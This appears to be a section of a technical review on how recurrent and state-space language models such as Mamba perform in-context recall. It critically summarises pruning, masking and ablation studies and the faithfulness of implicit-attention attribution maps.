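Trying more learning rates doesn't always help. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), raising or lowering the peak rate about threefold did not improve Gated DeltaNet's recall over long sequences, even though training had started with two pairs and increased the number towards 4,096. The paper suggests that a larger state would probably help. Capacity estimates can help explain such failures. A model that fails near its predicted limit may simply lack memory, while failure far below the limit suggests a problem with training or a missing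 part of the circuit.

One successful run shows that an architecture of a given size can solve a task, but repeated failures across seeds, learning rates and curricula don't prove that it can't. Those failures still matter in practice, because thousands of trial runs are too expensive for a large language model. An architecture that recalls well only within a narrow range of learning rates is therefore a risky choice, even if weights that solve the task exist.

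## Does the same circuit do recall in pretrained language models?

A pretrained language model learns recall from ordinary text, where keys span several tokens, values follow at varying distances and nothing marks a token as a query. Experiments on such models support the broad outline of the recall circuit, in which the model first binds a key to its value and later retrieves the pair. However, these steps often happen in separate layers, and it is rarely clear how the model matches a query to its key. Some of the experiments change the model's activations or weights, while others only record its answers.

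### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Recurrent models match transformers on many knowledge benchmarks but do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, unless they train for much longer. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this gap to recall. A question in the MMLU format looks like this:

```
Who wrote Middlemarch?
A. Jane Austen
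B. George Eliot
C. Charlotte Bronte
D. Thomas Hardy
Answer:
```

The model must answer with a letter, so even if it has learned that George Eliot wrote the novel, it still has to look up which letter precedes her name. The knowledge benchmarks that Bick and colleagues used for comparison score the full text of each answer, so they don't require this lookup.

Two heads in different layers perform the lookup. A gather head combines each option's tokens into the option's last token, the newline, so the newline after option B holds information about both the letter and the name. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt puts most of its weight on the correct option's newline and copies the information there, including the letter.

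The gather head does the recall circuit's binding, and the aggregate head does its matching and readout. In the designed circuit, a single short convolution does the binding, but it could not do so here because it spans four tokens, and the letter, the full stop, the two names and the newline make up at least five. The match is also looser than in associative recall, because the end of the prompt doesn't repeat a stored key. The model instead has to favour the option that best fits what it knows about the question.

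### Finding the heads by pruning

Bick and colleagues searched for these heads in three models: Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer; Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses Mamba-1 layers; and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. They removed layers one by one from the end of each network. Scores on the knowledge benchmarks fell steadily, but MMLU scores held up until they removed one particular layer, then collapsed.

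They then took the smallest network that still did well on MMLU and found that its last two layers were both essential. In these two layers, they switched off all heads except the few whose individual removal had hurt the score. That left one gather head and one aggregate head in Llama, one gather head and two aggregate heads in Llamba, and four channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba, out of 8,192. The MMLU scores of these cut-down models, where guessing gives 25%, were:

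| Model | Both kinds of head | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Knowledge scores stayed between 37% and 39% throughout, so the heads do something specific to the letter format. After losing either kind of head, the two recurrent models kept between 38% and 53% of their above-chance score. Bick and colleagues' description of this loss as a collapse to nearly random answers is true only of Llama. One stage can evidently do part of the job without the other, perhaps because heads in earlier layers also gather some of the information.

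Llamba is also weak evidence that recurrent models develop this mechanism on their own, because it was trained to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, as expected from that training. Falcon-Mamba is a case independent of Llama.

Pruning probably exaggerates how much recall depends on a single head, because it removes any later heads that could have done the same work. Bick and colleagues tested the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B on recall from a list of 20 key-value pairs. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

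The effect of removing one head also depends on how the prompt ends. When the prompt ended without a space, so that the model had to evaluate awkward continuations such as "is84", removing a single head affected recall with only 20 to 30 pairs. When it ended with a space, similar effects appeared only with much longer lists. Bick and colleagues suggest that the model spreads recall over more heads in that case.

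### Cutting entries of the implicit attention matrix

Removing a head shows whether the model needs it, but not which of its connections matter. Bick and colleagues therefore used a mask to restrict the remaining heads. The mask let gather heads move information only within an option and into its final token, and let aggregate heads draw only on those final tokens.

Masking attention in a transformer means setting the unwanted attention weights to zero. One can do the same in a Mamba model by computing the implicit attention matrix for the given text, setting its unwanted entries to zero and multiplying the result by the layer's inputs. Bick and colleagues report that the masked models scored as well on MMLU as the unmodified ones.

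This is strong causal evidence that the entries of the matrix matter in pretrained recurrent models. The heads' maps do more than resemble a lookup, since the models still answer correctly when only the entries needed for the lookup remain. "As well as" seems slightly generous for Falcon-Mamba, though, because by another measure in the same paper its selected channels recover 86% of the pruned model's score, compared with 95% for Llamba and 98% for Llama.

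The test covers only the last two layers of each pruned network. All earlier layers were unmasked and could have bound letters to answers in other ways. In the recurrent models, the short convolution also passes information from some of the answer's last tokens through the newline's column, even if the gather head contributed nothing.

This finding seems to disagree with the small-model study that initially classified Mamba as using direct retrieval. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's shallow models and synthetic tasks, but the study's later version removes much of the disagreement.

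### Why recurrent models aggregate less well

Bick and colleagues attribute the weaker recall of recurrent models to blurrier attention patterns. Llama's aggregate head attends sharply to the newlines. The corresponding Mamba heads also attend to the newlines but put some weight on neighbouring tokens, and the gather heads spread weight across the boundaries between options. They suggest this happens because the fixed-size state makes it hard to separate adjacent tokens.

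This is plausible, since recurrent layers lack the exponential that sharpens softmax weights. The convolution may add to the problem because it computes the write vectors of neighbouring tokens from overlapping windows, which is likely to make them similar. Bick and colleagues did not test this second cause.

They tested whether aggregation is the weak step. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a Mamba-2 layer to reproduce its output, then combined these layers without further training. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then swapped the original Llama layers back in, one at a time. Most swaps had little effect on the MMLU score or lowered it, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Swapping in only that layer's main aggregate head raised it to 44%, and adding a second aggregate head accounted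 for the rest of the gain.

So the imitation failed mainly at aggregation. Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained to work together, scores 60.7% on MMLU, so the 33% is probably due as much to the piecemeal training as to any limit of the Mamba-2 architecture.

### Removing heads from complete models

Most benchmarks need knowledge as well as recall, and pruning would lower scores by harming both. For a wider comparison, Bick and colleagues therefore used unpruned models. They switched off each head in turn, measured recall from a list of 20 pairs, and ranked the heads by how much recall fell. Then they switched off the top-ranked heads together. Zamba2-7B, the third model in the table, has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, and they switched off only its attention heads.

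| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | SWDE | GSM8K | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1% | 90.8% | 27.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 38.7% | 74.0% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7% | 20.0% | – | 69.1% |
| Llamba-8B | 30 | 58.1% | 18.1% | – | 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 65.1% | 91.7% | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| Zamba2-7B | 30 | 54.0% | 43.7% | 18.4% | 67.3% |

GSM8K consists of school math problems, which Llamba's training did not prepare it for. The drop in performance on these problems suggests that solving them requires repeatedly retrieving numbers and earlier steps from the context.

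The effect of removing attention heads can depend more on a task's format than on its content. Bick and colleagues compared two versions of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Removing 20 heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score from 54.9% to 47.3% on the ordinary version, and from 84.3% to 49.3% on a conversational version of the same questions, in which the model has to write out its answer.

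Llamba-8B lost very little on MMLU. Bick and colleagues conclude that a recurrent model relies on many weak heads, so no small group is indispensable. This may be right, but removing one head at a time is a poor way to rank heads that can replace one another, because each removal does little damage. The 30 heads they removed may therefore not have been the most important. Llamba-3B, a smaller model of the same design, lost nearly a fifth of its MMLU score when the first ten heads were removed, so a gradual decline isn't a general feature of Mamba-2.

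The printed list of Llama's 50 most important heads omits both heads that pruning had singled out, even though removing the aggregate head lowered the score by 24 points on a list of 20 pairs. The broad contrast between recall and knowledge is convincing, but the exact set of heads is less certain.

### Which layers do the recall in mixed models?

In Zamba2, attention layers appear to do the aggregation. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads in two layers and zeroed only the last row of each head's attention matrix. The heads could still move information between earlier tokens, but not to the position where the model answers. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at 70%. The recurrent layers were intact but could not make up for the loss.

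The intervention isolates the readout well but does not show which layers do the gathering in Zamba2. Its recurrent layers may bind letters to answers before attention retrieves them. The intervention also does not show that recurrent layers cannot aggregate, since training puts little pressure on them to learn this when attention can already do it.

Zeng and colleagues' result for Qwen3.5-9B, where recall from a list appeared at a single attention layer, supports the same conclusion. So in these two models, an implicit attention matrix computed for the recurrent layers may contain no large entry for the answer even when recall succeeds. In that case, one would have to look at the attention layers instead.

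Bick and colleagues also recommend placing the few attention layers of a mixed model near the middle of the network, because that is where the critical heads appeared in each model they studied (layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and Llamba, 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba). They did not train mixed models with different placements to check this.

### Names in Mamba-370m

An earlier study followed a single task through a complete, unpruned Mamba. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters and sentences like this one:

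```
Then Ana, Ben and Cleo went to the shop. Cleo and Ana gave a book to
```

The correct continuation is Ben, the only person not mentioned twice. The model completed about 96% of such sentences correctly. The task involves storing names and outputting one of them, but the model has to detect which names are repeated because there is no key it could match to a value.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso relied mainly on interchange interventions. When they replaced the input of one layer at one position with the input from a sentence with a different name, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. To find which layers have to move information between tokens, they started with a model in which every layer's convolution received its input from the altered sentence, then restored the layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first worth restoring, and every resulting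 set contained layers 15 and 39. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it mostly processes tokens individually.

One experiment replaced the input to layer 39's convolution separately for each position in its window. The result depended on the window position that reads the previous token, when the convolution was processing the token just after a name. So the layer's own convolution moves each name one position forward, and the state-space layer stores it from there.

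This is the same shift as in the designed circuit, but here the model learned it from ordinary text. Its purpose is less obvious, because the token after a name here is a comma, "and" or a verb rather than a value. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave the reason open. Perhaps the layer learned the shift because what follows a name is often worth storing with it, and applies it even where it doesn't help.

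They also changed the stored names directly. For each name, they averaged the input to the state-space layer at the position after it over 50 to 100 sentences. They then subtracted the average for the original name and added the average for another. In more than 95% of cases, the model then favored the answer that fitted the new name. Averages are cruder than activations from a matching sentence, so this success suggests that the layer stores names in a simple, additive form.

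The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but swapping them between those names and the two in the second sentence worked much less well. Layer 39 therefore receives repeated names in a different form. Its convolution can't be the cause, because it doesn't reach far enough back to distinguish the two sentences. (In this model it reaches only two tokens back, since the weight for the third is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.) Some earlier layer must already have compared the names or at least marked the second sentence. So the study locates the storage and the readout, but not the matching.

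The readout happens at the end of the prompt. Changes to the stored names affected the state all the way to the last token, and only the layer's output at that token mattered for the answer. In a reduced circuit, cutting all of the layer's other outputs lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

These results imply that the important entries in the last row of layer 39's implicit attention matrix should be one column after each name, although Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not compute this matrix. In a map labelled with the original tokens, the labels on those columns would be only commas, conjunctions and verbs.

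The evidence comes from one model and a few sentence templates of about 20 tokens, with single-token names. The account is detailed, but it may not hold for longer texts or other kinds of recall.

### Lists of arbitrary pairs

Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models a task much closer to associative recall. The prompt asks the model to complete a sequence of random pairs, each with an eight-letter key and a five-digit value, and ends with one of the keys:

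```
bqtrwmke=40718, zhfupaxc=93356, lodvynsi=27104, zhfupaxc=
```

An answer counts as correct if the model's most likely continuation starts with the right value, here 93356. The four models tested have 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters and were not trained on the task. Results are averaged over 30 lists of each length, with 32 queries per list.

In every model, accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew. The largest model did best, but the three smaller ones did not rank by size. Koren and colleagues fairly describe the decline as the same qualitative trend as in their synthetic experiments, but any model with limited memory would show it, and so would one whose recall is disrupted by long lists. They changed nothing inside the models, so the test can't show whether binding, matching or readout failed.

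Still, the format rules out the simplest version of the designed circuit. The prompt ends in an equals sign, and so does every stored key. If that sign is its own token, a read vector computed from the current token alone would match all the pairs equally well. The random letters also split into several tokens, and different keys may share some of them. To succeed, a model must combine several of the key's tokens before matching, using its convolutions, its earlier layers or both.

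### Channels with a long memory

Position in the list matters as well as its length. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, tested Falcon-Mamba-7B and a Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters on lists of short statements:

```
Ana likes Tom. Raj likes Eva. Lea likes Max. ... Ana likes
```

The lists had 8 to 128 statements, with 50 lists for each position of the queried statement. Recall was best for statements near the start (primacy) and the end (recency), and worst for those in the middle.

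The recency effect follows from decay, since recent statements have decayed for fewer steps. Inserting random tokens between the list and the query lowered accuracy, especially for the most recent statements. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because the first statement has decayed the longest.

Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that hardly decay. For each of the N numbers in a channel's state, they multiplied the decay factors from the second token to the end of the list. A channel counted as long-memory if the product was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of its numbers. With 16 statements of four tokens each, a product of 0.7 requires an average decay factor of about 0.994 per step. In Falcon-Mamba, such channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

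They then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set the decay to zero in those channels at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of random channels.

Setting the decay to zero at a step cuts off all earlier inputs in the matrix, but not the write at that step. This is less selective than the masks of Bick and colleagues, but easy to do.

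The comparison with random channels is less informative than it looks, because most of them would have lost the first statement by the end of the list anyway, so wiping their state early makes little difference. The result does show that the model uses what the slow channels preserve, but not how the query later selects the right person.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest drop required looser thresholds of 0.5 and 50%, again across three layers. The effect was weaker with 32 statements, probably because the model already had trouble recalling the first statement.

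Recall also depends on the starting state. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros, recall improved in the middle of the list. They suggest that an empty starting state favours early statements. The implicit attention matrix can't represent this effect because it is derived for an empty starting state, so it has no column for anything stored before the first token.

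The dip in the middle was deeper when all statements used the same verb than when each used a different one. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's step sizes, but their measurements don't fit that explanation well. Step sizes were smaller on average when repetition was frequent, which should slow forgetting, and the captions of two of their figures give opposite directions for the effect.

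Interference between keys is a simpler explanation. If every verb is "likes", the last token of the query matches every statement, so only the name before it can identify the right one. If the verbs differ, either the name or the verb is enough. The equals sign causes the same difficulty in Koren and colleagues' lists, and this interference would affect matching even if the state lost no information.

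### Channels that copy

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used prompts made of random tokens to remove meaning from the text. They chose one token, repeated it several times with other random tokens in between, and ended the prompt with it. A model with an induction-like circuit should predict one of the tokens that followed the repeated token earlier. They averaged over 5,000 prompts so that no particular token could explain the result.

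All seven models in the study, four transformers and three with recurrent layers, gave these tokens a higher probability than their neighbours, but the absolute values were small. When the repeated token had occurred three times before the end, Mamba-130m gave each of the three tokens that had followed it a probability of about 1%, whereas a model that only copied would give each a third. Random text provides little basis for predicting repetition, so these values may understate what the circuit can do. The ablations below therefore measure changes in a weak signal.

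Bajaj and colleagues scored each channel by how strongly its output affected the log probability of the correct token, using gradients. They then zeroed the output of the highest-scoring channels and, for comparison, of equally many random ones. The table gives the reduction in the copying signal, with negative numbers where the signal grew:

| Model | Channels removed | High-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
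| Mamba-130m | 1% | 68% | −92% |
| Mamba-130m | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Mamba-130m | 10% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90% | 39% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17% | 10% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 5% | 68% | 43% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 10% | 97% | 59% |

The results are clearest at 5% in the two Mamba models, where the high-scoring channels carried almost all of the signal and random channels carried very little. At 1%, the results are inconsistent, and removing random channels nearly doubled the signal in Mamba-130m. RecurrentGemma also contains local attention layers, so its copying may not depend on recurrence alone.

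The random control shows that the damage doesn't come just from the number of channels removed. The high-scoring channels could still be important for predictions other than copying, so the control doesn't show that they are specific to it. Five percent of all channels is a much larger share than the handful that Bick and colleagues kept in Falcon-Mamba, although that handful was in only two layers and they left all the earlier layers untouched.

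A second experiment required a more selective match. Five short episodes, separated by 200 random tokens, each contained a different cue, the same middle token and a different target:

```
K A 3 ... M A 8 ... R A 5 ... T A 1 ... W A 6 ... M A
```

The correct continuation is 8. The current token, A, occurs in all five episodes, so the model must also use the cue before it. The transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the right target the highest probability. Mamba-130m and Falcon3-Mamba-7B were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end of the prompt, even though decay alone would make those the easiest. In Mamba-130m, removing 5% of the channels reduced the signal by 64% when the channels were high-scoring and by 27% when they were chosen at random. Removing 10% reduced it by 82% and 62%, respectively.

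The weaker results of the two Mamba models could come from any part of the circuit. The layer may fail to store the cue with the target, or it may store both but compute its read vector mostly from A, which would return all five targets at once. Zeroing a channel's output can't separate these possibilities, because it removes the result of binding, matching and readout together. Separate interchange interventions on the write vector at the target and the read vector at the query could distinguish them.

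## What does the matrix leave out?

Computing the implicit attention matrix would not be enough to identify which step failed in those two Mamba models either. The matrix describes how a state-space layer weighted its inputs on one text. It leaves out how the tokens produced those weights and most of what happens before and after the weighting.

### Tokens that act through the weights

In the three-step example used to derive the matrix, the last row was (1.2, 4.8, 3), the inputs were (1, 0, 2) and the output was 7.2. The second token added nothing to the output directly because its input was 0, but it set the decay of 0.5 applied to the first input. A different token with the same input and write vector but a decay of 0 would reduce the first weight from 1.2 to 0 and the output from 7.2 to 6.

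The recall circuit depends on this kind of influence. In A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the last row of the exact circuit has a single nonzero entry, at the 3. Both B's have a weight of zero, yet replacing either would change the output. Softmax attention has the same limitation, because its weights also don't show the queries and keys that produced them.

For the same reason, a weight does not measure how sensitive the output is to the input. Suppose a layer reads one token with input x, its write coefficient is also x, and its read coefficient is 1. The output is then x². At x = 3, the matrix entry is 3, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output of 9. Using the same entry to predict the output at x = 4 gives 12, but the layer returns 16.

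### Mixed columns, cancelling weights and averaged channels

The short convolution blends neighbouring tokens, so a column labelled with one token can mostly reflect another. If the convolution takes 80% of each input from the previous token and 20% from the current one, a large weight in column 2 is mostly weight on token 1.

A weight also gives no information about the content it multiplies. Weights of +3 and −3 on two equal inputs cancel in the output. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, which would make these two entries look equally important.

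The 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 has nearly 100,000 matrices. Averaging over channels makes them manageable, but it can hide strong signals. If a token has a weight of 4 in one channel and −4 in another, the average is zero, even though the two channels may feed different parts of the output.

### A clear row and a wrong answer

The matrix doesn't show the value-decoding error in Koren and colleagues' compressed circuit, so a row can clearly pick out the correct value even when the model answers wrongly. Suppose the digits 3, 7 and 8 have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.98, 0.2), all of length one after rounding. A query for B puts a weight of 1 on the correct value, 3, and a weight of 0.2 on the 7, so the layer retrieves (1, 0.2). The dot products of this vector with those for 3, 7 and 8 are 1, 0.2 and 1.02, so the model answers 8, even if 8 appears nowhere in the text.

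The model would have answered correctly if the weight on the 7 had been exactly zero. The small leftover weight caused the error only because the vectors for 3 and 8 are so similar, and no map of the weights can show that similarity.

The matrix also leaves out the gate, which is applied after it. A weight of 5 in a channel whose gate is 0.01 therefore has an effective size of 0.05. In the S4D circuit, the gate does all the matching.

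Mamba-2 then normalizes the gated output, which lets tokens affect one another's contributions. For example, with two channels, normalization divides both outputs by their root mean square. If only one token contributes, adding (1, 0), the result is (1.41, 0). If a second token adds (0, 7), the result becomes (0.2, 1.4). The first token's contribution has shrunk to a seventh of its size, although its weight hasn't changed. Later layers may amplify it, reverse it or make no use of it.

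### Folding the block into one matrix

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, worked out the extended matrix mentioned earlier, which includes most of these steps. For one channel of a Mamba block, the output is y = Hx with

$$H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

Here x is the input before the convolution, and α is the original matrix. The other three matrices are:

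- M, the convolution written as a matrix, with a shifted copy of the filter in each row.
- Z, a diagonal matrix for the activation after the convolution. SiLU multiplies a number u by sigmoid(u), which lies between 0 and 1, so Z holds one such factor per position.
- W, a diagonal matrix that holds the gate's value at each position.

For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix in front represents the normalization. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for other recurrent models, including RWKV and Griffin.

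In the three-step example, including the convolution that takes 80% from the previous token changes the last row from (1.2, 4.8, 3) to (4.08, 3.36, 0.6), if we ignore the activation. The first entry is now 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 4.8, and the largest weight has moved from the second token to the first. A gate of 0.5 at the last position would then halve the whole row.

H reproduces the channel's output exactly for the given text, apart from biases, which the derivation ignores. The derivation also treats the gate, the activation and the normalization as fixed numbers, although all three depend on the input. The extended matrix therefore covers more of the block, but has more parts that would change if a token changed. Each channel still has its own matrix, and the formula omits the projections that mix channels, so it doesn't show which channels matter to the block's output. Wolf and colleagues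 still plot absolute values.

### Following each token's contribution

In LATIM, Pitorro and Treviso rearrange the computation to obtain a vector for each pair of tokens, which represents what token j adds to the block's output at position i:

1. Find token j's share of each convolution output that it reaches, which by default means its own position and the next three.
2. Multiply each share by the matrix weight from that position to i, separately in every channel, and include the skip term.
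3. Multiply the result by the gate at i and, in Mamba-2, by the normalization factor for this text.
4. Apply the output projection and add up the shares.

The result combines all channels the way the block does, so nobody has to choose or average channels. It also reflects the content of the inputs.

Applying SiLU to each token's contribution separately introduces an error, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1 to a convolution output, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is only 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error because they found that other approximations were worse. In Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

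They also retrained the model without the activation, which removed the error. This hardly changed translation quality (83.3 on the COMET scale, compared with 83.4) or the accuracy of the maps, so the approximation seems to do little harm, at least for translation. The fixed factors that Wolf and colleagues use would give an exact split without retraining. Since sigmoid(2) is 0.88, each token would receive 0.88 of the 1.76, but each token's share would then depend on the other token.

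To draw a map, one still has to turn each vector into a single score, and the choice matters. Suppose that three tokens contribute 3, −3 and 1 to an output that consists of one number, so the output is 1:

| Score | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the contribution (ℓ2) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ALTI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ALTI scores each contribution by how much closer it brings the total to the actual output, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores to sum to 1. The first two contributions, which cancel, both score zero. This is misleading too, because removing just one of them would change the output to −2 or 4.

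A third score, ALTI-Logit, measures how much each contribution raises the score of a particular output token and traces this effect through the layers. In the example with the wrong answer 8, the stored 3 contributes 0.98 to the score for 8 and the 7 contributes 0.04. A map of these numbers would still highlight the 3. The 7 stands out as the cause only in the difference between the scores for 8 and 3, to which the stored 3 contributes −0.02 and the 7 contributes +0.04.

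### Testing the maps on images

A map is faithful if the inputs it marks as important are the ones the model relies on. Ali and colleagues tested this mainly with a small Vision-Mamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is faithful, masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should lower it slowly.

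They turned the matrices into maps in three ways. "Raw attention" averages the matrices over the layers. "Rollout" averages over channels within each layer, adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the layers' matrices together. "Attribution" also weights the entries by gradients for the predicted class. Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests with their extended matrix:

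| Map | Matrix | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Original | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Raw attention | Extended | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | Original | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Rollout | Extended | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | Original | 16.6 | 39.6 |
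| Attribution | Extended | 11.4 | 51.3 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 |

The extended matrix beats the original one in all six comparisons on the same Mamba model, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the original matrix omits steps that matter for classification. The comparison with the transformer is harder to interpret because, as Ali and colleagues suggest, Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They warn against using this comparison to call one model more explainable than the other.

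Rollout averages over channels before it multiplies the layers, a weakness that better matrices can't remove. Suppose a model has two channels. The first layer carries a token only in channel 1, with a weight of 2, and the second layer reads only from channel 2, also with a weight of 2. If nothing between the layers mixes the channels, none of the token gets through. But the average weight in each layer is 1, so rollout would give a connection with a weight of 1.

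Both groups also compared the maps with outlines of the main object in each picture. With attribution, the average overlap was 54.2% for the original matrix, 62.5% for the extended one and 60.6% for the transformer. Leaving out parts of the extended matrix gave:

| Parts included | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5% |
| All except the activation | 62.4% |
| All except the gate | 55.8% |
| All except the convolution | 50.6% |
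| State-space layer only | 53.2% |

Adding the gate and activation without the convolution made the map slightly worse than the state-space layer alone, so including more of the block doesn't necessarily improve the map if an important step is still missing. Overlap with the object is also only an indirect measure of faithfulness. If a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it, a faithful map should highlight the water, but this test would penalize that map.

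### Testing the maps on text

For text, Wolf and colleagues used pretrained Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. One test starts from an empty text and adds the most relevant tokens first, which should quickly restore the model's output. Another removes the least relevant tokens first, which should change the output as little as possible. The extended matrix raised the score on the first test by about 2% and reduced the error on the second by 10% to 13%, much smaller gains than those for images. One caption in the paper reverses which direction is better, but the paper defines the tests clearly.

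Wolf and colleagues also used the maps to help build prompts with worked examples. On a sarcasm test, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.1% with the original matrix and to 56.2% with the extended one. On the two other tasks, accuracy with the two matrices differed by at most 1.2 points. These gains show that the maps are useful, but a prompt can help without reflecting how the model originally reached its answers.

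Copying is closer to recall. Pitorro and Treviso trained eight-layer models with 13 million parameters to repeat strings of 50 tokens, then checked whether the maps linked each copied token to its source. They also fine-tuned pretrained models to translate German into English and compared the maps with human word alignments. The table gives average precision for copying and, for translation, the alignment error of the 370-million-parameter models. MambaLRP is an earlier method for Mamba-1 that passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

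| Map | Copying, Mamba-1 (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 (higher is better) | Translation, Mamba-1 (lower is better) | Translation, Mamba-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.47 | – |
| LATIM, ℓ2 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

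LATIM improves on the original matrix throughout, but no single score is best everywhere. The translation results favour methods that produce a separate map for each layer, because Pitorro and Treviso report the best layer for those methods, whereas MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit combine all layers.

Both tests compare a map with what the task requires, not with what the model does. The copying test also counts links one place to either side of the exact source as correct, because the maps showed that the models had learned a slightly shifted pattern. This is reasonable given what the convolution does to the columns, but Pitorro and Treviso therefore judged the maps by a standard partly based on the maps themselves.

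One of Pitorro and Treviso's examples shows that a neat map can easily seem more faithful than a messier one. A prompt gave the number 4612365 for the key "determined-consignment" and 5661907 for "itchy-obligation", then asked for the second number. The model returned the first. LATIM's map highlighted the two numbers, while the original matrix also put weight on words such as "determined" and "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso call these words misleading. But "determined" is part of the key whose number the model wrongly returned, so the weight on it could help explain the error.

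### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention maps explain a model's predictions before Mamba existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation, and proposed further tests, such as checking whether a model does just as well with uniform weights. Pitorro and Treviso hold that attention weights alone can be unfaithful but remain useful in many applications.

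The matrix's weights can also differ from gradients. In the example where the output is x², the weight at x = 3 is 3 but the gradient is 6, because the gradient includes the input's effect on the weight.

The argument about alternative weights carries over too, and the lack of a softmax makes it stronger. In a Mamba-2 head, 64 channels may share one row of weights. On a text of 1,000 tokens, there are then at least 936 independent ways of changing that row without changing any of the 64 outputs. A softmax head with values of the same size has almost as many, but its weights must stay between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Signed weights can grow without limit as long as they cancel. With three equal inputs, for instance, the rows (0, 0, 1), (3, −3, 1) and (300, −300, 1) all give the same output. (The freedom to rotate a trained model's weights is a separate matter, because such rotations leave the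 matrix unchanged.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model can't choose its attention weights freely for each example, because they are tied to its other parameters. This applies at least as strongly to a recurrent layer. Changing the write vector or decay at one token affects every later row, and the small state limits the rank of the matrix. So an alternative row that gives the right output for one query may be impossible to obtain without spoiling the outputs for other queries.

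A row can no longer be read as a distribution of attention. If it sums to 9, for example, a weight of 0.5 doesn't represent half the attention. Measures that compare maps as probability distributions require nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and rescaling the absolute values to meet that condition discards the signs. The test with uniform weights also needs adapting. A natural counterpart is a layer whose coefficients don't depend on the input. In Gu and Dao's comparison with S4, such a layer did far worse on Selective Copying, so the way the input sets the weights clearly matters for at least that task.

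### What an intervention adds

A map describes one run of the model. An intervention compares that run with a changed one, and the result depends on the change. In the three-step example, setting the second weight alone to zero has no effect, because the second input is zero. Replacing the second token with the one that sets the decay to 0 lowers the output by 1.2. Together, the two results show that the second token affects the output through the decay, not through its own content, which neither the map nor either intervention could show alone.

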